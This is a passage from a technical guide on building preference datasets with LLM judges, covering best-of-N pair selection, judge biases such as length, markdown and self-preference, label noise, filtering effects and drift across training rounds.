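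Wide gaps are useful because a reward model trained on limited data makes estimation errors, and an error has to exceed the gap to reverse the ranking. The price is a loss of what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. If $\lambda$ is small, two reward functions can give nearly the same score differences on the training pairs but different ones on the pairs that matter in the test. When $N$ is large, nearly every independent-variant pair includes the very best response. If the rejected response is the worst of $N$, nearly every pair compares the best with the worst. A reward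 model trained on these best-versus-worst pairs would learn that a clear explanation of why the sea is salty beats nonsense, but might not learn which of two decent explanations is better.

Pukdee and colleagues derive an accuracy bound whose error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$. Increasing $N$ raises $N^2$, which reduces the error term, but it also lowers $\lambda$, which increases it. Their lower bound on $\lambda$ shrinks exponentially with $N$, but their upper bound includes a part that doesn't shrink, so a developer can't use the theory to determine the best $N$.

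### Testing the tradeoff

The predicted tradeoff appears on synthetic data. Pukdee and colleagues used 16 items with a known quality function and tested on all comparisons equally. Large $N$ worked best with few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upward, $N=2$ matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it scored up to 10 points higher than $N=8$.

They also tested this on real text, using prompts from UltraFeedback, responses sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model to decide which response was better. Larger $N$ again helped when pairs were scarce. Smaller $N$ caught up as pairs became plentiful but never moved ahead. They suggest that the test comparisons were not spread evenly over all possible responses, so the lack of mid-quality responses in the training pairs mattered less. Best-versus-worst beat best-versus-random with few pairs and performed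 about equally with many.

Pukdee and colleagues derive a rule for choosing $N$, the number of responses generated for each pair. The rule is to use a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and to use a small $N$ and generate more pairs when labels are easy to get. In their UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$, which needed half as many generated responses.

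For an automated judge, the case for small $N$ is stronger than they make it. They count choosing the best of $N$ as one label and say it takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons. A knockout tournament has $\log_2 N$ rounds but takes $N-1$ comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ would need 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the other option. Large $N$ makes more sense when a person can pick the best of several images at a glance.

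Their other rule is that the base distribution should include plenty of responses that fall in quality between the ones the reward model most needs to tell apart. The learned gap between two responses widens faster with $N$ when the policy often writes such intermediate responses. For example, a developer who wants the reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones should sample from a policy that writes many mediocre answers that aren't dangerous.

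They tested this by making responses from one band of the quality range more or less common before selection, with $N=4$ and 512 pairs per dataset:

| Task | What raised accuracy | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses, or fewer low-scoring ones |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
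| General requests (UltraFeedback) | Fewer mid-to-high-scoring responses | More mid-to-high-scoring responses |

The safety result is the most convincing because it follows directly from the prediction. The mathematics result needs more interpretation. This policy's typical response already scored about as well as the correct answers in the test, so using fewer medium-scoring responses may not have removed useful near-misses. Pukdee and colleagues call the evidence from the score distributions on general requests weaker. All of these experiments evaluate only the reward model, so they don't show what happens to a policy trained on the same pairs.

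### How far apart the two responses should be

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored up to 200 responses per prompt with a reward model and trained four models with DPO. With best-versus-worst pairs, performance fluctuated or fell as the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200, whereas it should have improved if such pairs were ideal.

They then fixed the number of samples at 200, marked seven points in each prompt's reward distribution, and trained on each of the 21 possible pairs. The best rejected response was usually about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that rejected response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically judged benchmark, about three points higher than pairing the best response with the worst.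 Very close pairs did much worse. With the same chosen response, a rejected response one standard deviation above the mean gave 34.63%.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as chosen and the worst of five random samples as rejected. The worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected sample's exact score probably matters less than avoiding the very lowest-scoring sample.

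*AIR* also favours a moderate gap. Training on pairs two or three points apart on the judge's scale beat training on small-gap pairs by 1.29 points on average and large-gap pairs by 5.42. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that pairs with large, consistent gaps can make DPO converge faster. The two findings are compatible, because fast convergence doesn't guarantee a better model. In Xiao's experiments, best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy.

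Practice is close to this advice, perhaps because sampling takes a lot of compute. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a pipeline that takes the best and worst of only four responses. It also excludes pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That filter would have dropped the row about the sea, whose chosen answer is about four times as long as the rejected one. It keeps out some pairs in which an answer won because of its length, but it also removes pairs in which a fuller explanation deserves to win.

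### Selecting on noisy scores

So far the judge has been perfect. Now suppose that its score is the true quality plus random error, where quality has a mean of 0 and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 1. The judged scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The expected best of eight draws from a normal distribution is about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response has an average judged score of $1.41 \times 1.42 \approx 2.0$. Half of the variation in the scores is error, and so, on average, is half of the winner's lead. Its true quality averages about 1.0. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general rule. The true advantage of the winner is $h^2$ times its measured advantage, where

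$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

One test of this used models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The setting is different, but the arithmetic of selection is the same. When versions were selected on 16 test items, the winner's lead over the average candidate shrank on fresh items to between 1% and 51% of its original size. The predicted ratio of the new lead to the original was, on average, within 0.064 of the observed ratio.

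In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate this overstatement from the loss that comes from picking the wrong candidate. The best of the eight would average 1.4 in true quality, so choosing by the noisy score loses 0.4 in quality and also exaggerates the winner's score by 1.0. Selecting with one measurement and estimating with another can correct the exaggeration, which Berman and colleagues found worked best when the options are similar. A developer who runs the judge three times could use two runs to choose the pair and record the third as the score. This removes only the error that varies between runs.

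Despite the inflated scores, selection makes the labels more accurate:

| N | Chosen response's judged score | Its true quality | Best-versus-worst pairs with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 11% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4% |

The scoring error is often large enough to reverse the order of two candidates. The top and bottom scores among eight candidates are about four points apart, and chance alone rarely produces a gap that large.

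If the judge's errors are random, this is an argument for a larger $N$. But suppose the judge gives extra points for flattery, and differences in flattery move the score as much as differences in quality do. The numbers in the table stay the same. At $N=8$, only 4% of the labels are wrong, so someone who checks them will think the dataset is excellent. But by the same calculation, the chosen response is the more flattering one in 96% of pairs, up from 75% at $N=2$.

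A policy can learn flattery from the text, but not random error, which nothing in the text predicts. Selecting the extremes puts flattery in nearly every chosen response. If a few responses are extremely flattering, the problem gets worse as $N$ grows, because those outliers take more of the top places. More comparisons from the same judge don't help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons can't separate quality from the judge's preferences about presentation without some further assumption or outside labels.

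### Filters that remove the difficult pairs

A pipeline that scores responses separately usually drops tied pairs, which can discard many pairs that the same judge could label by comparing the responses directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores. Most of GPT-5's ties were therefore between responses that differed in quality. When GPT-5 directly compared 3,662 pairs that it had tied but the reference had not, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

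Tie rates also depend on the judge. *DIAL* (2026), a study of position bias, retained 21 judges whose tie rates on Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.2% to 17.5%, and excluded another that declared ties more than half the time on every dataset. When ties are discarded, changing the judge can therefore change which pairs remain, even if the responses stay the same. A developer could instead keep ties and train towards a 50% probability for each response. In *RENEW* (2026), this made little consistent difference, but its models predicted simple game environments, so the result may not carry over to chat.

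Judging each pair in both orders and dropping it if the verdicts conflict can remove a large share of the data. Across eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests responses containing advertisements, an average of 31.4% of verdicts changed when the order did. The filter also removes a larger share of hard pairs than of easy ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the pairs closest in the ranking and 4% of those furthest apart.

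The filter reduces position bias. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge of computer code gave separate verdicts on several criteria, and these favored the response shown first by 12.9 percentage points. After the filter removed about a third of the verdicts, the margin was −0.9 points, close to the human figure of +1.6. The filter also lost fewer comparisons than a filter on whole pairs would, because it dropped single criteria and kept the pair. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a random winner when the two orders give conflicting verdicts. Doing this in a training set would keep the close pairs but make about half of their labels wrong.

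Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs do little harm if the aim is to rank texts, since swapping two nearly equal texts barely changes the ranking. This is a reasonable defence of the filter in early rounds. But they also expect close pairs to matter more as tasks get harder, and a policy that has stopped making obvious mistakes will need to learn from those pairs.

Dropping verdicts that the judge is unsure about has a similar effect, which depends on how the pipeline measures confidence. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better, its answers were off by 12 percentage points on average, while confidence taken from the model's token probabilities was off by 27. A filter that used token probabilities would remove many sound verdicts and keep many doubtful ones.

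**Failures only.** Some pipelines store only the outputs that the judge fails. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and the judge fails 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The judge is correct on about 95% of all outputs, but the pipeline stores 450 bad outputs and 475 good ones, so more than half of the stored "failures" are mistakes. Without a count of the passes, it is also impossible to recover the policy's failure rate.

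Filters can also leave data that is correct but completely one-sided. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses logs from Copilot Arena, which offers programmers two code completions to choose from. After filtering, the preferred completion is always the second one, so a judge that always picked the second would score 100%.

### Better agreement from the same judge

Filters that remove hard pairs make the judge look more accurate. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. At those rates, a judge given 500 pairs of each kind would be right about 80% of the time. If a filter dropped 400 of the close pairs, the judge would be right on about 89% of the rest. The remaining labels are more accurate, which helps training, but the judge hasn't improved, and the 89% is not a reliable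 estimate of its accuracy on the next batch of unfiltered responses.

Landesberg's scoring experiment shows the same effect on real data. GPT-5's scores agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie. When ties counted as half right, the figure was 55.2%, barely better than guessing.

Filtering can also bias test sets. For their mathematics test, Pukdee and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a correct and an incorrect response. They also required the reward model to score the correct response at least two points higher, because it often gave wrong answers the higher score. This was fair for testing whether a new model could learn that reward, which was their purpose. It would be misleading as a test of whether the reward model can recognise correct mathematics, because the filter removes the cases it got wrong.

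Even without a filter, a bad judge can have the same overall agreement rate as a better one. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. Those that erred on pairs close in quality recovered the correct ranking much better than those that erred on easy pairs. Reports should therefore break agreement down by the size of the quality gap and give the number of pairs in each group.

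### Counts to take before and after each step

Every selection step needs counts from just before and just after it. Totals alone aren't enough, because a filter that removes 20% of all pairs may remove most of one kind. *DIAL* reports retained and discarded totals for each dataset, but an auditor also needs the breakdowns below.

| Selection step | What to count before and after | Warning sign |
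|---|---|---|
| Logging prompts | Prompts by source, topic and the policy's pass rate | Few stored pairs from the hardest prompts |
| Getting candidates | Chosen and rejected responses by the model that wrote them | One model writes nearly all the chosen responses |
| Picking a pair | Quality gaps, and how often the longer or more flattering response wins | Hardly any close pairs, or a feature that wins far more often in stored pairs than in random ones |
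| Dropping ties | Tied pairs by judge version and prompt type | The tie rate jumps when the judge changes |
| Dropping conflicting orders | Conflicts by quality gap, and wins by position | Most losses are close pairs, or one position always wins |
| Dropping low confidence | Pairs by confidence level, with accuracy on human-checked examples | The filter removes as many right verdicts as wrong ones |
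| Keeping failures only | All outputs judged, with passes and failures | The number of passes is missing |

To get the counts for the pair-selection step, the developer uses the discarded candidates in the provenance record. In the flattery example, the more flattering response would win 75% of random candidate pairs and 96% of the pairs selected for storage, even though nearly all the stored labels are correct. For a small random share of prompts, the pipeline should also skip the later filters and store every candidate and verdict outside the training set. The developer can then test any new filter or threshold on these prompts first and see which pairs it removes.

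## Errors the judge writes into the labels

Selection can distort a dataset even when every label is right. In practice some labels are also wrong, and the harm they do depends on where they come from. If the two answers in the row about the sea are nearly equal and the judge picks the worse one more or less by chance, the error is random. If the judge picks the worse one because that answer opens with "Great question!", the error is systematic, and the judge will probably repeat it wherever it sees such an opening. If the judge picks the better answer but a script then stores the two responses in the wrong columns, the error is a processing fault.

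### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the judge flips a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. At the start of DPO training, every pair pushes the policy equally hard towards the response labelled chosen. Flipped labels cancel part of the push from correct ones, so the net push is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its strength without errors. That is 80% with 10% of the labels wrong, 50% with 25% wrong and 20% with 40% wrong. The net push is still in the right direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the number of pairs needed to detect it grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. In these three cases, that is 1.6, 4 and 25 times the number needed with error-free labels.

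Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, found the same dependence in a formal analysis of DPO and related methods. They study a model after a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still close to its starting value. In their setup, the prompts fall into two groups that call for opposite one-token answers. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere, so the groups form two clusters, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly packed each cluster is. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new prompts as long as

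$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $O$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. With enough examples, the tolerable error rate approaches 50%. When the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that formula, halving $\gamma$ costs as much data as going from perfect labels to 25% wrong ones.

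Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets and flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. In one dataset, the average representations of the two groups were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held up to fairly high error rates. In the other, they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy began to fall steadily at much lower error rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups more widely and tolerated label errors better, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated errors less well. The same labels can therefore be good enough for one model and too noisy for another, so Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training.

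These results are reassuring about random errors, but they come from one-token answers, which have no length, tone or formatting for the model to pick up by accident. The experiments also limited the number of training steps, which matters because the extra weight DPO gives to wrong labels can build up as training goes on.

### Systematic errors teach the wrong lesson

Collecting more data doesn't fix a systematic error. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Gemini chose markdown more often than prose by 76 percentage points, or 88% to 12% if there were no ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on such labels would learn to give markdown a bonus of $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2.0$ points of reward, so a plain answer would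 have to be two points better to tie. With ten times as many labels, the model would only estimate that bonus more precisely.

To pin a verdict on one feature, an experimenter needs pairs that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. The 2024 CALM study had already measured a range of judge biases but, as Soumik points out, it didn't compare ways of reducing them. His own dataset has 375 pairs:

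| Feature | Pairs | How the two responses differ | Unbiased verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 50 | They are identical | Tie |
| Length (padding) | 50 | One expands the other without adding facts, from 64 to 178 words on average | Tie |
| Length (completeness) | 25 | One is the other cut to about 40% of its length | The complete response |
| Style | 100 | Same content in markdown and in prose, with 50 pairs shown in both orders | Tie |
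| Model of origin | 150 | Different models answered the same question | Tie |

The bias score is the share of verdicts for the feature minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. Soumik ran five judges between April and June 2025, which means that the results describe models more than a year old:

| Judge | Bias towards padding | Bias towards markdown | Prefers the complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
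| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |

**Position.** No judge scored above 0.04 for position, and Soumik calls the bias negligible. That seems too generous for anyone building a training set, because a judge that can answer "tie" can easily do so when the two texts are identical. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts, GPT-4o declared 14 ties when it saw each pair once. When it saw both orders and conflicting verdicts counted as ties, there were 83. So the order still decided a fair number of verdicts between responses that differed, much as it did in Qian's experiment.

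**Length.** Three judges favoured padded answers and Claude slightly favoured unpadded ones, so a developer can't assume that a judge favours length. The direction of the bias also varies among reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one correct. The correct answer was either about as long as the wrong one or padded to around 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models rejected the correct answer more often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

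Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to one that began "I'm not entirely sure", and that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. A policy trained on their preferences would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Pukdee and colleagues used to label their pairs.

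**Style.** Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the style pairs and picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too wide for that to explain.

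The preference also depends on the topic. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but showed no preference for creative writing. If the mix of prompts changes between rounds, the average bias in the labels will change, even if the judge stays the same.

### Does the judge favour its own answers?

A judge may pick its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these causes by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored all 2,000 from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each model then judged its own answers against other models' answers that counted as equal,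 seeing each pair in both orders.

The self-preference score is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For the baseline $\rho_{\text{null}}$, the judge compares equally good answers by two other models, one of which is marked as the target. The baseline is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the target both times.

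Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, +0.307, picking its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, with 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured the others, and three showed no clear preference. Models that judged well were not necessarily fair. Of the thirteen that could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, only three had a score within 0.08 of zero.

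The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, each pair enters the baseline once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. That corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but not for a judge that favors markdown and also writes a lot of it. The quality scores could favor markdown too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for it in Soumik's test. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, many of them chosen to be hard. That is decent support for the method, though it leaves room for shared preferences of this kind.

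Answers resembling the judge's own win more often than they should, and for training data this effect matters more than its cause. It matters most in pipelines like Arena Learning, where the candidates come from several models. Yang and colleagues couldn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from models of the same family.

### Better prompts, and what they leave in place

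Soumik tested several remedies on the MT-Bench comparisons and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The remedies were to judge both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, to score five criteria in a rubric, to reason step by step before the verdict, or to do all three. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the benchmark's labels, in percent:

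| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, all three | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
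| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |

Judging each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties, raised every judge's score slightly on MT-Bench and lowered every judge's score on LLMBar. An extra tie was often right on MT-Bench, where 24% of the human labels are ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so each extra tie there was an error. A training pipeline that drops conflicting pairs would lose those rows instead of mislabelling them. But GPT-4o's score fell by 11 points on LLMBar, so the pipeline would discard many correct verdicts on pairs with a clear winner.

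Adding only a rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and on LLMBar it lowered Llama's score from 66.5% to 58.5%. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice because it never did worse than the plain prompt on either benchmark. Combining all three gave the best result on MT-Bench, 71.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude reached 69.5%. A million labels would cost roughly $1,000 with Flash and $15,000 with Claude.

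A judge can agree with people more often and still become more biased. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's preference for padding from −0.12 to +0.14 and its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. The preference for padding increased in four of the five judges, including GPT-4o, where it went from −0.04 to +0.28. This may be a good trade for ranking models on a leaderboard, but it could be a bad one for training labels, because random errors largely cancel out and the policy learns the biases.

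Reasoning alone cut the markdown preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those are still large biases, and Soumik found no prompt that reduced the preference for padding across all judges. He recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging, which deals with markdown without relying on the judge. Length is harder to fix because shortening an answer changes its content.

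To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This lowered the self-preference score by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, but LongCat-Flash-Chat's score fell by 69.9% and the other three scores fell by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to explain before choosing, the remedy that worked best on LLMBar, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

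### Panels that share a bias

Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same pairs, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the developer has paid three times as much for the same labels. Soumik cites some studies that found diverse panels more reliable and another that found adding judges can amplify certain biases.

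His style pairs show how amplification can happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude picked markdown on 97%, 90% and 83% of the 30 pairs that he and the volunteer also judged. If their choices were independent, a majority vote would pick markdown 98% of the time, which is further from the human rate of 57% than any single judge. Requiring a unanimous vote, as Shopify did, would be worse, because the panel would agree on about 73% of the pairs and pick markdown in nearly all of them.

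A panel is more useful when its judges are biased in different directions. Claude's slight bias against padding could partly offset Llama's bias toward it, and pairs of responses on which the two disagree are worth reviewing. Before paying for a panel, a developer should therefore test each judge separately and compare the direction of the biases. Models from different companies don't necessarily make a diverse panel, since Google's and Anthropic's models had nearly the same bias toward markdown. Running one judge three times provides even less diversity.

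### What published noise rates measure

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
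| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with a trained model's prediction and flags the labels that look implausible. Pan and colleagues give few details of how they ran it and don't report having people check the flagged samples. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, makes far fewer mistakes than people do.

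A flag only means that a model's prediction differs from the label, and the prediction may be wrong. If the model can't predict a dataset's labels at all, its predictions will differ from about half of them, however good the labels are. SHP's 47.77% is close to that. The format of the data could also inflate the figures. The paper's method works with labels on single responses. If the estimates for paired datasets also label each response separately, a bad answer that was correctly preferred to a worse one would look mislabelled.

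The low noise estimates are no more reliable. If a judge consistently favours markdown, the model learns to predict that markdown wins and flags the rows where prose won. The estimated noise rate can therefore be very low even when the judge is strongly biased. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own training method, which drops suspicious samples, could fail when errors look like real patterns. But they treat the three datasets with the lowest estimates as clean enough to serve as ground truth in their experiments.

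Estimates for the same dataset also vary. Im and Li cite earlier work that estimated the noise in HH-RLHF at about 25–30%, well below the 39% here. Such estimates are useful for choosing which rows to read first, but people have to label a random sample to find out how many labels are wrong.

### Processing faults

A processing fault can reverse correct verdicts in bulk. It usually affects everything that passed through one script, so nearly all the labels from one source or judge version may be reversed while the rest are unaffected. If the affected batch makes up 5% of the dataset but contains all the refusals, the overall error rate still looks low, but $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 on refusals and training pushes the policy in the wrong direction there.

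Judging both orders makes this error possible. After the second call, the script has to translate the verdict back, because "A" now refers to the other response. If Qian's script had skipped that step, it would have thrown out the 307 pairs on which the judge was consistent and kept the 75 where the judge had picked the same position twice, so none of the stored labels would have reflected quality.

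Soumik's own analysis had a related fault. He had asked a model to expand each short answer, and his original calculation used a response's position to identify the longer one. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. A judge that always chose the longer response would therefore have scored only $(34 - 16)/50 = 0.36$ instead of 1. The published version uses the actual length, which changed the conclusion: three of the five judges now favour longer answers. However, the paper still lists among its main claims that all of them prefer shorter ones. Correcting data doesn't automatically correct the claims already derived from it, or a model already trained on a faulty release.

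The same study has two smaller problems that are easy to miss in a live pipeline. The verdict counts for GPT-4o with both orders add up to 391 instead of 400, so nine comparisons are missing without explanation. Soumik also requested GPT-4o and the Gemini models by general names, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. He notes that this limits how reproducible the results are. In a growing dataset, the judge could change in the middle of a round while the provenance record stayed the same.

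### Signs and cheap tests

Most of the tests below need only 50 to 100 pairs. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a percentage is up to 14 points either way, so a test can catch a large preference like Gemini's for markdown but not a slight one. The tests cover only features that someone already suspects, so they can't replace an automated search for unknown biases.

| Error | Visible sign | Cheapest test |
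|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same pair gets different verdicts on different days | Repeat the same calls in the same order and count the changes |
| Position | One position wins more often although the order is random | Swap the order and count the conflicts, using responses that really differ |
| Length | Chosen responses get longer or shorter from round to round | Pad good answers without adding facts, and check that complete answers still beat truncated ones |
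| Style | Chosen responses contain far more markdown than rejected ones | Judge the same content in markdown and in prose, in both orders |
| Dislike of hedging | Chosen responses rarely express doubt | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and compare them with wrong ones |
| Self-preference | Answers by the judge's own model win unusually often | Compare them with equally good answers by other models, in both orders |
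| Bias shared by a panel | The judges agree with each other far more than people do | Have people label 30 of the unanimous pairs without seeing the verdicts |
| Reversed labels | The judge's written explanation praises the rejected response | Send pairs with an obvious winner through the whole pipeline and read the stored rows |
| Lost verdicts | Wins, losses and ties don't add up to the number of pairs sent | Compare the two totals after every batch |

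## How distortions grow from round to round

A judge's error does limited harm if it stays in one batch, but in a growing dataset the model trained on that batch helps to make the next one, so the error can grow. Which errors grow, and how fast, depends on what the developer does with the judge between rounds.

### Frozen, replaced and self-trained judges

A developer can freeze the judge, using the same model and prompt to label every batch. Many teams instead replace the judge when a better model or rubric becomes available. The judge can also be trained on the dataset it labels, as in self-rewarding training, where the judge and the policy are the same network.

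| Judge | What can drift | Where the drift becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The policy, towards whatever the judge overvalues | The judge's scores keep rising while an independent measure stalls |
| Replaced from time to time | The meaning of a label, in a jump at each replacement | The old and new judges disagree about the same pairs |
| Trained on its own labels | The policy and also the standard that measures it | Only in labels from outside the loop |

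A judge that stays the same can still distort the data more with each round. If it consistently prefers longer responses, the policy learns to write longer ones, and in the next round the judge picks the longer of two responses that are both longer than before. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that after three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO, the policy's responses were about three times as long as GPT-4's. Its win rate had risen quickly, but the win rate corrected for length was only 12%. With a penalty on length, the responses grew much less, and the average score from the reward model still rose from −6.57 to −5.28 and then −4.31. Those scores are comparable because the same reward model gave them all, but they are weak evidence of quality because the policy was trained to raise them.

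Replacing the judge can interrupt this drift. In Soumik's tests, Llama favoured padded answers and Claude slightly disfavoured them, so switching from Llama to Claude would stop rewarding padding in new rows. But the rows Llama had already judged would still reward it, so the policy would be learning from two standards. A shift in scores caused by the new judge could also be mistaken for progress or decline in the policy.

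A self-trained judge is the hardest kind to monitor. If it starts scoring longer answers higher and the policy produces longer answers, the scores rise and the judge's verdicts look as consistent as before, so neither measure reveals the bias.

### How far a self-trained judge can drift

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) derives a limit for this arrangement, using an image tagger as its example. People post photos with the tagger's labels, and the developer later collects those photos to train the next version. The same reasoning applies to a judge.

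Distortion can be tracked through one trait, such as the share of verdicts that favour the longer response. If people favour it in 55% of pairs, the *gap* of a dataset or a judge is the distance between its share and 55%, in percentage points. Each round adds $m$ human labels and $k$ labels from the current judge, keeps all earlier labels and retrains the judge on the full set.

The derivation also needs the calibration error $d$, which is the furthest the judge's share can be from the share in its own training data. If the longer response wins 58% of the pairs in the data and $d$ is 0.5 points, the judge will favour the longer response in 57.5% to 58.5% of new pairs. The limit then follows in four steps:

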